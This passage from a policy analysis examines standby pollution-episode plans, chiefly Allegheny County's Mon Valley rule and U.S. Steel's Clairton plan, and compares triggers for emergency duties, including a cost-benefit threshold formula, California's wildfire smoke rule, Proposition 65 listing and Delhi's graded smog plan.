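U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works is in the Mon Valley, along the Monongahela River south-east of Pittsburgh. It is the largest coke plant in the country, according to WESA's public radio report *When a Mon Valley Air Pollution Episode alert is issued* (2023). Allegheny County, which includes the valley, has long had an episode rule much like the federal one. The county's *Air Pollution Episodes* (2017) calls for more detail from firms, including the percentage reduction and how long they need to act once notified. In 1997 the county also required a separate three-phase plan for Clairton, with the pollution levels that would start each phase to be set in the plan itself.

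Neither rule did much on days when pollution was high but not extreme. The Allegheny Front's *A new rule requires Mon Valley polluters to ease up* (2022) reports that until recently no rule had required the coke works to cut its pollution on such days, probably because the thresholds were too high. The older county rule starts its first stage at 350 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. The federal health standard for PM2.5 (particles at most 2.5 micrometres across) is a 24-hour average of 35. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Pennsylvania; Allegheny County Open Burning Revision* (2024) found that the valley's monitors had recorded no PM2.5 level above 140.4 since 2012. Air could therefore stay well above the health standard for days without triggering a plan written for much worse air.

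After a six-day inversion in 2019 angered the public, the county health department wrote a rule that took effect in late 2021. It covers 32 municipalities and applies to the larger emitters, including any site whose permits allow at least 6.5 tons of PM2.5 or 10 tons of PM10 a year. The department issues a watch when it forecasts that the 24-hour average of PM2.5 will exceed 35 micrograms. It issues a warning when a monitor's average over the past 24 hours exceeds 35 and the department expects the conditions to last another day.

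Each firm's plan has a part for each phase. During a watch, the firm must check that its equipment works properly and have enough staff and materials to carry out the warning measures within 24 hours of the notice. The warning part must list the measures that reduce particles, how long each takes to start, and how much each will reduce them.

GASP's *A Resident's Guide to Allegheny County's Mon Valley Air Pollution Episode Rule* describes the department's instructions to firms. A firm must list every process that emits particles and every available way to reduce those emissions, say which ways are feasible, and justify rejecting the rest. It must show its calculations, using average daily emissions from 2017 to 2020 as the baseline, and be able to sustain the measures for a whole episode. Episodes have usually lasted four days. These instructions are much better than Appendix L's because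 a reviewer can see what the firm chose to leave out.

### What happened when officials read the plans

The department received 16 plans and rejected six at the end of January 2022. GASP's *Allegheny County Air Quality Program Approves 10 Mon Valley Episode Rule Plans* (2022) reproduces the department's announcement. The county's current list shows seven sites with orders to modify their plans. The seventh, Magnus Products, joined the scheme in January 2022 and submitted its plan later.

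The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Six Allegheny County facilities must adjust 'unacceptable' emissions plans, health department says* reported that several plans had no procedures for keeping records, or did not list the specific actions a plant would take on a warning day. U.S. Steel had miscalculated the cut for Clairton, and the correct figure was only about 3 per cent. Allegheny County Health Department's *Clairton Coke Works Legal Matters* adds that the order required larger cuts from thirty processes and required the company to count condensable particles, which leave a chimney as gas and turn solid or liquid in the open air.

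The firms had thirty days to resubmit or face fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day. All six had approved plans by April 1. Clairton's approved plan promised a cut of between 11 and 24 per cent, according to The Allegheny Front, or between 11.9 and 19.3 per cent, according to PublicSource. By either account, the promised cut at least tripled because the regulator reviewed the plan and sent it back.

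The results at U.S. Steel's other two sites are less impressive. The department had called a 4 per cent cut at the Edgar Thomson steel plant "insufficient", but a year later PublicSource gave the company's estimate as 3.9 per cent. PublicSource did not say whether that figure came from the original plan or the revised one. If it came from the revised plan, the department accepted nearly the same cut it had refused. The department approved the plan for the Irvin plant, where U.S. Steel estimated a cut of 0.69 per cent, without ordering any changes. The company says most of the reduction comes from Clairton because emissions are greatest there and cuts are most feasible. That may well be true, but the public has no target to check it against.

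### How often the plans have run, and to what effect

PublicSource reported five warnings in 2022 and seven in all by early 2023. WESA counted at least 20 watches and warnings combined between January and July 2023. Warnings have continued in 2026. The Allegheny County Health Department issued a watch on July 15 (*Code Red Air Quality Alert for Pennsylvania and Mon Valley Watch Issue*), and a warning followed the next day. WPXI's *Certain Allegheny County companies warned to reduce emissions until air quality improves* covers another warning from the same year. The department's page on the rule has no running total, so it is hard to say whether warnings are becoming more common.

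Allegheny County Health Department (2026) announced the July warning alongside a Code Maroon alert, which marks the worst category of air on the national index. A Mon Valley plan has no stage above the warning, so a firm must take the same measures on a Code Maroon day as on a day just over the threshold. The county can still issue an emergency order or use its older rule, but a drafter who wants larger emission cuts when the air is worse should include further levels in the plan, as Appendix L and Delhi's staged smog plan do.

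Nobody has shown that the rule reduces pollution. Readings fall after a warning, but they also fall when the weather changes, as GASP's director, Patrick Campbell, pointed out to PublicSource. The department planned to use records of wind, pressure and inversion strength to model each episode without the plans. Officials conceded that seven warnings were too few for a robust answer. In July 2023 the department told WESA that it still needed more data, and it does not appear to have published a result since.

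A U.S. Steel spokesperson told Vellucci (2022), in *Mon Valley air quality prompts another pollution warning*, that the company uses an internal weather tool and often starts its warning measures before the county issues a watch or a warning. If so, residents gain some hours of protection, but the plan's effect is harder to measure because emissions just before a warning no longer show what the plant would have emitted without a plan.

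The size of the promised cuts limits what the plans could achieve. If every particle at a monitor came from Clairton, and the concentration fell in proportion to the plant's emissions, a cut of 11.9 per cent would bring a reading of 40 micrograms down to about 35, and a cut of 19.3 per cent would bring a reading of 43 down to about the same level. Higher readings would stay above the health standard. The real effect must be smaller, because other sources contribute and an inversion also traps pollution from earlier days. Officials call their aim "peak shaving", which is a fair description.

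Firms may also start cutting emissions late. PennFuture (2021), a state environmental group, objected to the draft because a watch requires no cuts and a warning depends on a 24-hour average. If the concentration jumps from 15 micrograms to 75, the average takes eight hours to pass 35, and residents breathe the worst air in the meantime. PennFuture wanted firms to make some reductions during the watch, which would change the plans but not the threshold. This is a cheap improvement wherever a plan includes steps such as wetting dusty roads or postponing truck deliveries.

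The plans also depend on the department issuing the warning. GASP (2022) complained that the average passed the threshold by 8 a.m. on October 11, 2022 and kept climbing, but the department issued no warning, and the air exceeded the federal standard the next day. The rule requires a warning only if officials expect the conditions to last, so they may have followed it, but without a warning the plans did not take effect that day.

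### Choosing between a template and a tailored plan

A template suits thousands of small firms with similar hazards, as in New York. It fails when firms adopt it without adapting it, and the result is identical plans that list controls for equipment the site doesn't have. A tailored plan fits the site, but the firm chooses the measures and may leave out expensive ones. The sign of this failure is a short list of measures with no explanation for the missing ones, as in several of the Mon Valley plans.

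Under Appendix L, the regulator sets the goal for each industry and level, and the firm writes the method. This middle course deserves wider use. The Mon Valley instructions improve on it by requiring firms to justify what they leave out. A drafter could combine the two as a workable default for any hazard that differs from one site to another.

### Approving plans or only filing them

Without an approval step, nobody would have caught Clairton's faulty spreadsheet before an episode. But approval takes staff and time. The Mon Valley process ran for more than six months after enactment, with only 16 plans to read. A regulator with thousands of plans could read those from the most dangerous sites and a random sample of the rest. If it only files the plans, it will find their errors during the first activation.

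The law also has to specify which plan applies while officials are still reviewing a firm's submission. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022) reported that six firms had no approved plan when a Mon Valley warning was issued on March 15. The department had told them to follow their rejected plans for the time being, so Clairton had to make a cut of about 3 per cent that day. The older county rule handles this better. It requires the firm to carry out the plan under review, but lets the department specify other measures if it finds the plan unacceptable. The department can also write the plan itself if the firm fails to resubmit one or ignores the requested changes, so the firm gains nothing by stalling.

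A drafter also chooses whether to allow public comment on the plans. PennFuture objected that residents had no say in them, though many affect poor and minority neighbourhoods. The department did not add a comment period, but it now posts the plans, its approvals and its modification orders online. Publication may be enough for a factory's dust controls. For plans that contain security details, a drafter could publish a summary and let independent reviewers read the full text.

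### Reductions that someone can check

The Mon Valley rule requires an estimate of each reduction but sets no minimum. Before the county adopted the rule, GASP and PennFuture asked for stated levels of reduction. One reason not to set a minimum is that a single percentage would be trivial for one plant and impossible for another. A drafter could still set a total for the whole area and divide it among the firms, or set a minimum that a firm can escape only by proving it infeasible. Without either, an official and a firm can agree on a reduction of 0.69 per cent and both comply with the rule.

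The baseline matters as much as the percentage. A plant that polluted heavily in the reference years can promise a large cut that only brings it down to its legal limit. The county fined U.S. Steel about $4.6 million for pushing coke out of Clairton's ovens without pollution controls between January 2020 and March 2022, a period that overlaps the last baseline year. If those emissions went into the average, complying with the plant's permit would count as an emergency measure. The older county rule explicitly allows this, since the first phase of its plans aims only to bring emissions down to the normal legal limit. Measuring cuts from the permitted level, or from actual emissions if they are lower, would remove the problem.

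For each measure, the plan should also give the number of hours between notification and full effect. A plan is weak if a measure takes longer than the hazard allows, or if the firm will choose the measure on the day. U.S. Steel's Clairton plan has some of the second weakness, because the company decides the actual steps "per episode". The company has good safety reasons for flexibility, but inspectors can't easily tell whether a crew followed a plan that left the choice open.

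### Drills and review dates

Appendix L does not require drills, and EPA's summary of the Mon Valley rule mentions none. Firms in the valley can do without drills more easily than firms in most places, because watches make them check their staff and equipment several times a year. Firms planning for a rare hazard don't get this practice, and the British pandemic strategy, which nobody had properly tested, shows the danger of going without it.

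In a useful drill, the firm carries out as much of the plan as it can without stopping production, and compares the time each step took with the time the plan allows. If the plan allows two hours to call in extra staff and it takes six in the drill, the firm must either change the staffing or correct the plan. Unannounced drills will reveal more problems, particularly at night and on weekends. If drills always meet their targets, the firm has probably rehearsed only the easy parts.

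Plans also need dates for review. The older county rule requires a firm to report any change that affects its plan within thirty days, which works if someone at the firm remembers the plan. The Allegheny County Health Department's *Mon Valley Episode Rule* page, updated in July 2026, shows how quickly plans go out of date. Two of the original 17 sites have closed or are winding down. At least two others have new owners or names, but the approved plans on the page still carry the old ones, and the page lists no newer versions. The plans may still work, since a change of name need not alter the equipment, but someone should have to confirm that. A drafter can require a review every year, after every activation, and whenever the owner, the equipment or the responsible manager changes. The simplest way to check whether a plan is out of date is to call the phone numbers in it.

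### Records after the event

Firms in the Mon Valley must record what they did during a warning, but they don't have to send the record to the county unless it asks. PublicSource found that the department had neither received nor requested U.S. Steel's reports for four of the five warnings in 2022. The department did supply records for one episode in late April, when the plants took steps such as leaving coal in the ovens longer and cutting truck trips.

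Campaigners called this a gap in oversight. Campbell wanted each firm to submit a public account of what it did during every warning. Matthew Mehalik of the Breathe Project, another local group, said no one was evaluating the measures in real time. The department replied that it judges compliance from reports and certifications the firms file twice a year.

The department's answer covers whether a firm claims to have complied, and a false certificate can have legal consequences, but it is weaker on whether the plans work. An official who reads a certificate in July cannot easily check what a furnace was doing in January, and the department had not collected the episode records it needed for its evaluation. A two-page form, due within a week of each warning, would cost a steel company very little. It could list the measures taken, the start and finish times, the estimated reduction and any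 step that failed.

The regulator should report on episodes too. The older county rule requires the department to publish an account of every second- or third-stage episode, including how well the control measures worked. EPA's summary of the Mon Valley rule mentions no such duty. Copying the older requirement into the new rule would have met much of the criticism. EPA approved the new rule in April 2024, which made it enforceable under federal law as well. Good records are now more valuable because federal inspectors cannot rely on the county staff's memory.

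### The people who carry out the plan

Appendix L gives workers no part in writing the plan. The Mon Valley instructions suggest that managers go through the procedures with employees, hold shift meetings and put extra people on call, but do not suggest consulting employees beforehand. New York required consultation only for plans that employers wrote themselves.

Firms should consult crews on both kinds of plan, and the consultation can be simple. The supervisor of each shift could sign a statement that the crew has read its part, can do it in the stated time and has listed anything it cannot do. Operators know details that a manager may not, such as which valve sticks or which furnace takes an extra hour to cool. Without consultation, the night crew might first read the plan when the warning arrives.

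## Choosing what sets the duties off

A crew can know its safety plan and still not act on it until something triggers its duties. New York left that decision to one official's judgment, and the rule around Pittsburgh combines a monitor reading with an official's forecast. Under other laws, the duties start when a public index reaches a stated number or a scientific body lists a substance. The choice of trigger matters most while people still disagree about whether the danger is real, so it helps to know how probable a hazard must be before protection is worth its cost.

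### How likely the hazard must be

Suppose the active duties cost C a day, counting lost production, extra staff and inconvenience. If the hazard is real, it causes a loss of L a day, and the duties prevent a share e of that loss. An official who puts the probability of the hazard at p can expect the duties to save p × e × L a day. A designation therefore pays when

p > C / (e × L)

If C is $2 million, L is $100 million and e is 0.4, the duties would prevent $40 million of loss a day, and the threshold is 2/40, or 5 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, the official spends $2 million to save an expected $4 million. At 3 per cent, the expected saving is only $1.2 million, so she should wait.

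An official who designates a hazard when its probability is just over 5 per cent will raise a false alarm about nineteen times in twenty, and each of those decisions will still have been right. This affects how lawmakers should word the finding. If the statute requires the official to find that a hazard "exists", a careful official will probably wait until that is more likely than not. At a probability of 30 per cent, each day of waiting costs an expected $10 million. New York's wording, that a disease "presents a serious risk of harm", leaves more room to act early.

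L is usually the least certain of the three figures, and the threshold moves a long way with it.

| Loss per day if the hazard is real | Probability at which designation pays |
|---|---|
| $5 million | Never, short of certainty |
| $20 million | 25% |
| $50 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 5% |
| $400 million | 1.25% |

An official who doesn't know which row applies should use the average loss. Say there is a three-in-four chance that the hazard, if real, costs $20 million a day and a one-in-four chance that it costs $340 million. The average is $100 million, so the threshold is 5 per cent. Using the most likely loss, $20 million, would give 25 per cent, and averaging the two thresholds with the same weights would give about 19 per cent. Both are too high because the severe case accounts for $85 million of the $100 million average.

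If the severe case costs $740 million, the average loss doubles and the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent, so whoever imagines the worst case has a lot of influence over the threshold. A drafter can require the authority to publish its estimates of C, e and L, so that critics can at least challenge the one that most affects the result.

The threshold also depends on e, the share of the loss that the plans prevent. If e is only a tenth, the threshold rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and nobody has measured how much loss the HERO Act's plans prevented. A one-off start-up cost of $30 million, spread over a thirty-day activation, would raise C to $3 million a day and the threshold from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

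### An official's judgment, free or guided

Under the HERO Act, the health commissioner can designate any airborne disease he finds highly contagious and seriously harmful. This discretion suits a new disease. He can weigh factors the legislature did not have to anticipate, such as the season, the state of the hospitals or the arrival of a vaccine. He could in principle do the whole calculation above with the latest figures.

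The commissioner doesn't have to designate a disease, though, so the Act's sponsors couldn't say in August 2021 that he had broken the law by not doing so. The two findings also don't cover how well the plans' measures work (e), so a commissioner could lawfully activate every plan in the state against a disease that masks and distancing barely slow.

Appendix L guides the director's judgment with listed concentrations and a forecast. Because the criteria are published, outsiders can see when the director has not acted on them. This allowed GASP to object to the missing Mon Valley warning in October 2022, although the department could still use the forecast to defend itself.

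Criteria can also exclude a hazard that the drafters did not foresee. The Appendix L table covers only a few common pollutants, so a leak of an unusual solvent has no alert level. A drafter can avoid this by letting the authority designate a hazard on other evidence of comparable danger, provided that it gives written reasons. Good criteria would follow the formula by covering signs that the hazard is present, its severity, whether the measures in the plans work against it, and what those measures cost.

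### A measured number

California's wildfire smoke rule depends on an air quality reading, not on a regulator's designation. It uses the Air Quality Index (AQI) for fine particles (PM2.5) only. The AQI is a federal scale on which air above 150 is unhealthy for everyone. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, petitioners asked for emergency protection of outdoor workers above that level. The approved text, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Protection from Wildfire Smoke*, uses the same level but covers any workplace where the employer should reasonably expect exposure to the smoke, with exceptions such as buildings with filtered air.

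OSHA's *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention* rule, proposed in 2024, uses a similar trigger. Its duties begin at a set value of the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, or of an alternative measure that also accounts for sun and wind.

| | California's smoke rule | OSHA's proposed heat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trigger | AQI for PM2.5 of 151 | Heat index of 80°F |
| Duties | Check the air, inform and train staff, filter the air or move the work where possible, offer respirators | Water, a shaded or cooled break area, paid rest when needed, a gradual start for new workers |
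| Higher trigger | AQI for PM2.5 above 500 | Heat index of 90°F |
| Added duties | Workers must wear respirators | Fifteen minutes' paid rest every two hours, watching staff for symptoms, a hazard alert |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with a revision in draft | Not in force; OSHA planned a revised proposal for that month |

When a measurement sets off the duties, each site's duties depend on its own reading. They can begin at a vineyard under smoke while another vineyard fifty miles upwind carries on as normal, and they stop when the air clears. New York's designation, by contrast, covered both Buffalo and Long Island, whatever the infection rate in each.

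A numeric trigger works quickly only if someone checks the number, and the California text has a flaw here much like the one in the HERO Act's definition of disease. The whole section, including the duty to check the air before each shift, applies only where the AQI is already 151 or more. Read literally, it requires employers to check only once the air is bad. The training duty has the same problem. Cal/OSHA's *Proposed Revisions to Emergency Regulation Section 5141.1* (2019), a draft by the state's workplace safety agency, would have required employers to check from an AQI just over 100, but the approved text dropped that stage. OSHA's proposal avoids this problem by requiring the plan and the monitoring wherever an employer can reasonably expect heat at the lower trigger. It also requires firms with more than ten employees to put the plan in writing.

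A numeric trigger is hard to lobby against on the day, but someone has to take the reading. California lets an employer use any of several official websites or its own monitor, and a worksite is exempt if its own reading stays under 151. To limit falsely low readings, the employer must use a monitor that doesn't underestimate exposure or correct for its known error, and must put a trained person in charge. OSHA lets a firm choose between the two heat measures, but the heat index applies if the firm fails to name one in its plan or to monitor as required, so it gains nothing by being vague. Both rules also let an employer skip measuring if it assumes the worst level and gives the full protection, which is a sensible option for a small firm.

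A threshold borrowed from another agency's index can change meaning when that agency revises the index. EPA (2024) lowered the concentration at which air becomes "hazardous", an AQI of 301, from 250.5 to 225.5 micrograms of PM2.5, but California's rule still has the old figures in its own conversion table. At 240 micrograms, an employer that checks the federal website finds the air rated "hazardous", while one that uses a monitor and the rule's table finds it only "very unhealthy". Neither trigger now in force is set at 301, but California is about to add one that is. A drafter who borrows an index should either refer to it as amended from time to time or copy it in full and take responsibility for updating it, because mixing the two approaches produces two triggers.

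Agreeing on the threshold is the slow part. A 2022 California law required Cal/OSHA to propose making respirators mandatory for farmworkers at an AQI of 301 or higher, instead of only above 500. Paisan's *Cal/OSHA Mandated to Update Heat Illness and Wildfire Smoke Standard* gives the deadline as December 1, 2025 and describes strong opposition to the bill. Cal/OSHA posted a draft in May 2025. Its *Assembly Bill 2243 Wildfire Smoke Advisory Meetings* (2025), last updated in February 2026, still listed an advisory meeting to be held "at a later date".

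The draft keeps the level at 500 for everyone except farmworkers. In its comment letter, *Discussion Draft for Revised Regulation §5141.1. Protection from Wildfire Smoke* (2025), the California Industrial Hygiene Council, which represents the state's occupational health professionals, asked for one level for all outdoor workers, since a roofer breathes the same smoke as a fruit picker. The council is right about the health risk, but the draft has two levels because the legislature had voted only on farms.

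OSHA began work on its heat rule in October 2021. According to the federal agenda reprinted in J. J. Keller's *OSHA Construction Agency Rule List* (2026), the agency planned a revised proposal for December 2026 and final action in October 2027. Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice saying that these dates do not bind the agency. One obstacle is that the proposal uses a single national threshold, a heat index of 80°F, which is ordinary on a summer morning in Houston but hot for Seattle. That heat strains a body that isn't used to it just as much in either city. In *Advocacy Files Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Heat Injury and Illness Prevention* (2025), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small firms, argued against a "one-size-fits-all rule" and pointed to Nevada's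 regulation as a more flexible model. Nevada sets no temperature at which duties begin and relies on each employer's analysis of its own jobs.

OSHA's draft adjusts the trigger for new workers, who are most at risk. Inside Climate News describes a 28-year-old farmworker who collapsed and died in Florida in 2023, a day after arriving from Mexico. Under the proposal, an employer must either limit a new worker's time in the heat to a fifth of a normal shift on the first day and then increase it in steps, or provide the protections normally required at 90°F once it reaches 80°F, for the worker's whole first week.

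In the meantime, OSHA uses heat alerts to trigger inspections. In April 2026 it renewed a program that sends inspectors to randomly chosen workplaces in high-risk industries on days with an official heat advisory or warning, according to The National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026). A firm in one of these industries is more likely to be inspected on those days, but its duties don't change.

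### An expert body's list

Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in November 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. It also restricts discharges of those chemicals into drinking water. Neither duty applies to a chemical until the state lists it. The Los Angeles Times' *Governor Ordered to Add 201 Chemicals to Toxic List* reported that firms then have 12 months before they must warn and 20 before the discharge limits begin. Firms do not have to write a standby plan, but the grace period gives them time to prepare.

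A chemical can be added to California's Proposition 65 list in four ways. *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, from OEHHA, the state office that keeps the list, describes two committees of scientists, either of which can find that tests have clearly shown that a chemical causes harm. The state also lists a chemical if an "authoritative body", such as EPA or the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), has formally identified it as harmful. A chemical also qualifies if a state or federal agency formally requires a warning label on it, or if it is covered by certain references in the state's Labor Code, which are based largely on IARC's findings.

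All of these routes are slow. OEHHA's *Listing via the Authoritative Bodies (AB) Mechanism* (2025) sets out a notice, thirty days of public comment and at least sixty days between notice and listing. With the grace period, the first compulsory warning comes at least fourteen months after the notice, and the outside body may have spent years on its review before the notice. That delay is tolerable for a chemical that causes cancer over decades, but far too long for an epidemic.

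The outside list proved useful in the first few months. The statute, reproduced in the *2018 California Code* (2018), required the governor to publish a list by March 1, 1987, and said that it "shall include at a minimum" the substances covered by the Labor Code references. Governor George Deukmejian listed 29 chemicals. His officials told reporters that these were all the known human carcinogens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 65 Toxics List Released; Activists Sue*. The Los Angeles Times' *Angry Dispute Boils Around Deukmejian’s Toxics Listing* reported that he considered other chemicals only "suspect" and thought it "rather foolish" to list any that the state might later have to remove. The same article reported that scientists widely agreed that careful animal tests are a practical warning to humans.

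His caution made more sense for the discharge limits, which could be expensive, than for the warnings. A warning label costs little, so under the formula a low probability of harm would be enough to justify one.

In *AFL-CIO v. Deukmejian* (1989), a California Court of Appeal case, the AFL-CIO union federation and environmental groups sued to make the governor list more than 200 chemicals known to cause harm in animals. The governor argued that a court could not order him to use his discretion in a particular way. The plaintiffs answered that he had no discretion, because the statute had already fixed the minimum contents of the list, which left him a "ministerial duty". A trial judge ordered him to add 201 chemicals, and the appeal court agreed that the list had to include the animal carcinogens. New York's unions could not make this argument in 2021, because the health commissioner's decision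 was entirely a matter of judgment and there was nothing definite for a court to order.

Discretion returned through the power to choose the authoritative bodies. By June 1988 the governor's scientific panel, which held that power, had named only itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), and the same groups sued again. A drafter who wants an outside trigger should therefore name the bodies in the statute.

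The statute should also name the category of finding that triggers the duties. *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard*, decided in 2012, concerned whether California could list chemicals because IARC had classified them as "possibly carcinogenic". The court held that a possibility was not enough under a law about chemicals "known" to cause cancer. IARC had classified the evidence for scientists, without considering California's penalties.

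### Measures that wait for a missed target

The Clean Air Act uses a trigger that is partly a number and partly an official finding. A state with an area that violates a national air quality standard must adopt a plan to meet it by a deadline. The plan must include contingency measures, such as tighter limits on solvents in paint, which the state adopts in advance and holds back. They take effect if the area misses its deadline or falls behind schedule before then, "without further action by the State or the Administrator" of EPA. EPA has read this to mean no significant further action, so a state may notify firms, for instance, but can't wait until then to start writing the rule. EPA has generally expected the measures to be fully in force within sixty days of its finding.

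EPA must decide within six months of the deadline whether the area met the standard. It relies mainly on monitor readings, so the finding involves little judgment. The official's signature gives firms a clear date. The process is slow, but the hazard also develops slowly.

Courts have mostly decided whether the measures were really in reserve. EPA used to let states count reductions that were already happening, and a federal appeals court accepted this for Baton Rouge in 2004. In 2016 the appeals court for the western states rejected the practice in Bahr v. EPA, a case about dust around Phoenix. The court held that measures "to be undertaken" after a failure cannot be measures the state has already carried out. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2021 and struck down the part of EPA's national ozone rule that allowed the practice.

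Another case that year, about ozone in California's San Joaquin Valley, concerned the size of contingency measures. EPA had long expected these measures to deliver roughly one year's worth of the progress that the plan required, but it approved a single measure that would deliver far less, partly because other programs were already cutting pollution. The court sent the approval back because EPA had not adequately explained the change.

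These rulings create an awkward incentive, since a state must now hold back useful measures to have any in reserve. EPA's 2024 guidance lets a state justify a smaller reserve if it has already adopted every feasible measure. Even so, the courts' reading is right for standby plans, because the trigger changes nothing if a firm can fill its plan with things it does anyway. Letting Clairton measure its cuts from a period when it had broken its permit had the same problem.

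### What speaks for each trigger

| Trigger | Speed once the hazard appears | Resistance to manipulation | Fit to unforeseen hazards | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgment | Hours or months, depending on the official | Low | High | One named official, with no standard to judge her by |
| Judgment guided by criteria | Fast if the data are public | Moderate | Moderate, better with a catch-all clause | The official, against published criteria |
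| Measured number | Fastest | High on the day, if the instruments are honest | Low | The lawmakers who chose the number, perhaps long out of office |
| Expert body's list | Slowest | High against local pressure | Low until the body has studied the hazard | Scientists whom local voters cannot remove |
| Number confirmed by a finding | Slow, but with a deadline | High | Low | The official for a late finding, lawmakers for the number |

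Accountability is weaker in the last three rows than it looks, because when a formula doesn't set off the duties, everyone can say it worked as written. An official who fails to act can at least be questioned by name, though she has her own reasons to delay.

A drafter can combine a number with an official's judgment, and the choice between "and" and "or" greatly changes how often the plans take effect. Appendix L and the Mon Valley warning require both the reading and the forecast. Another law could activate the plans when the reading is high or an official finds danger. Suppose the reading is high in 80 per cent of real hazards, the official identifies 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The plans would then take effect in 94 per cent of real hazards with "or" and 56 per cent with "and". But "or" also produces more false alarms. If the reading is wrong on 10 per cent of quiet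 days and the official on 5 per cent, there is a false alarm on 14.5 per cent of quiet days with "or" and 0.5 per cent with "and". In practice the mistakes overlap, so the gap between "or" and "and" is smaller.

The formula helps in choosing between "or" and "and". When the duties impose little burden and the possible loss is large, the threshold is low and "or" is better. "And" is better for duties such as closing a city's factories, where a false alarm does serious harm.

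### Why stages make false alarms cheaper

The duties in the earlier example, which cost $2 million a day and prevent 40 per cent of a $100 million loss, could be split into two stages. The first would cost $0.4 million a day and prevent 15 per cent of the loss. The second would add $1.6 million a day and prevent a further 25 per cent. The first stage is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is at least about 2.7 per cent (0.4/15), and the second when it is at least 6.4 per cent (1.6/25).

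At a probability of 4 per cent, the undivided package would lose an expected $0.4 million a day, so a sensible official would do nothing. The first stage alone would gain an expected $0.2 million a day. If the hazard turns out to be nothing after ten days, the false alarm has cost $4 million instead of $20 million. The official also has ten days of better information before deciding on the expensive part.

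The gain from splitting the package depends on putting the measures that prevent the most loss per dollar first. If each half cost half the money and gave half the protection, both would be worth their cost from the same 5 per cent threshold, and the split would save nothing at that point. Plans often follow this order already, because checking equipment, postponing deliveries and handing out masks are cheap compared with stopping a production line.

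The steps should also be close enough together that the duties increase with the danger. At an AQI from 151 to 500, California's employers need only offer respirators. By the rule's conversion table, air at the top of that range holds nine times as many fine particles as air at the bottom, which is the reason for the dispute over 301. The rule does better above 500, where the respirator must bring the air inside it below 151, so the protection has to improve as the smoke thickens.

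A hazard may also develop faster than the stages allow for. The authority needs the power to go straight to the highest level, and firms need to know that it might, or they will assume that the first stage always leaves them more time. If the first declaration is an emergency, a steelworks will have had no warning stage in which to prepare its blast furnace for shutdown, so its plan should include a separate, rougher sequence for that case.

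## Deciding when to switch the duties on and off

Even a well-chosen trigger fails if the protection comes too late. To shorten the lead time, a drafter has to know which step takes the most time and how much harm each day of delay causes.

### Where the days go

Suppose a new respiratory infection reaches a state where employers have standby plans. When clinics first notice it, there are 20 new cases a day, and the number doubles every three and a half days.

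| Step | What happens | Days taken | New cases a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Test results reach the health department | 2 | 30 |
| Analyse | Staff confirm the disease and estimate how fast it spreads | 3 | 54 |
| Decide | The commissioner weighs the evidence and signs | 7 | 215 |
| Notify | Employers learn of the order | 1 | 263 |
| Start | Employers brief staff and put the controls in place | 3 | 476 |
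| Take effect | People infected earlier fall ill, and new cases stop rising | 5 | 1,280 |

The lead time is 21 days. If new cases then halve every week, the outbreak totals about 19,300 cases. If the commissioner had signed on the day she received the analysis, cases would have peaked at 320 a day and totaled about 4,700. The one-week delay adds roughly 14,500 cases, three-quarters of the outbreak.

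She would have had little sense of this at the time. On day 5 she sees 54 new cases. She should compare the cost of the duties with the harm that waiting adds, because that day's harm alone would make acting look not worthwhile. At $2,000 a case it is about $108,000, while the duties cost $1 million a day. Suppose another week would settle whether the outbreak is real. Waiting saves $7 million in duties but adds $29 million in harm if the outbreak is real, so she should sign at once if she thinks the probability that it is real is above 24 per cent (7/29).

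The steps follow one another, so a day saved on any of them is worth the same. A drafter should look for the cheapest way to save a day, which may be a tested email list rather than a better laboratory. The last step depends on biology, so no law can shorten it. In New York in 2021, the decision took up almost all of the last 32 days before the designation.

Not every hazard grows like this. Where the harm is steady, each week of delay adds a week's harm. In the dye works' river, delay does no harm until the flow reaches the dangerous level, and then it does a great deal.

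### Delhi's staged plan

Delhi's winter smog can build up in two days. The city's air quality index rose from 117 on October 31, 2026 to 324 on November 2, as Gupta (2026) reported in *Delhi-NCR Air Quality Turns ‘Very Poor’ For First Time This Season*. India's index uses a different scale from the American one. The Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), a public body for the capital and surrounding districts, responds through the Graded Response Action Plan, which dates from 2017. The stages below come from CAQM's *Implementation of the Graded Response Action Plan (GRAP)* (2025).

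| Stage | Delhi's index | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| I, "poor" | 201–300 | Dust control on building sites, road sweeping, extra buses and trains |
| II, "very poor" | 301–400 | Limits on diesel generators, higher parking fees, staggered hours in public offices |
| III, "severe" | 401–450 | A halt to most dusty construction, closure of stone crushers and mines, curbs on older cars |
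| IV, "severe +" | Above 450 | A ban on most trucks entering the city |

Each stage adds measures to those of the stages below it, and a sub-committee of the Commission issues an order to start each one. Many of the measures are instructions to public agencies, but the strictest restrictions apply to builders, quarries and vehicle owners.

Until 2022 the authorities waited for measured pollution, which for the top category meant fine particles above 300 micrograms per cubic metre and coarser ones above 500 for at least 48 hours. Under the revised plan, they were to start Stages II to IV at least three days before the index reached the forecast level, according to ThePrint. On 19 October 2022, CAQM decided to start Stage II because forecasters expected the index to pass 300 on the 22nd (CAQM, 2022). A good forecast lets regulators decide before the hazard arrives and gives them time for the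 later steps.

But officials can also use a forecast as a reason to wait. The index passed 400 on November 12, 2024, according to the lawyer assisting India's Supreme Court, but the Commission did not bring in Stage III until November 14. The Commission's lawyer told the judges that the index had been 418 on the afternoon of the 13th and that forecasters expected it to improve. Justice Abhay Oka replied, "if it improves you can go back to stage II", according to LiveLaw's *Delhi Air Quality Crisis* (2024). The court held that the Commission had a duty to start the stages in anticipation and "cannot wait for the improvement of the AQI", according to India Environment Portal's *Order of the Supreme Court of India regarding severe air pollution* (2024).

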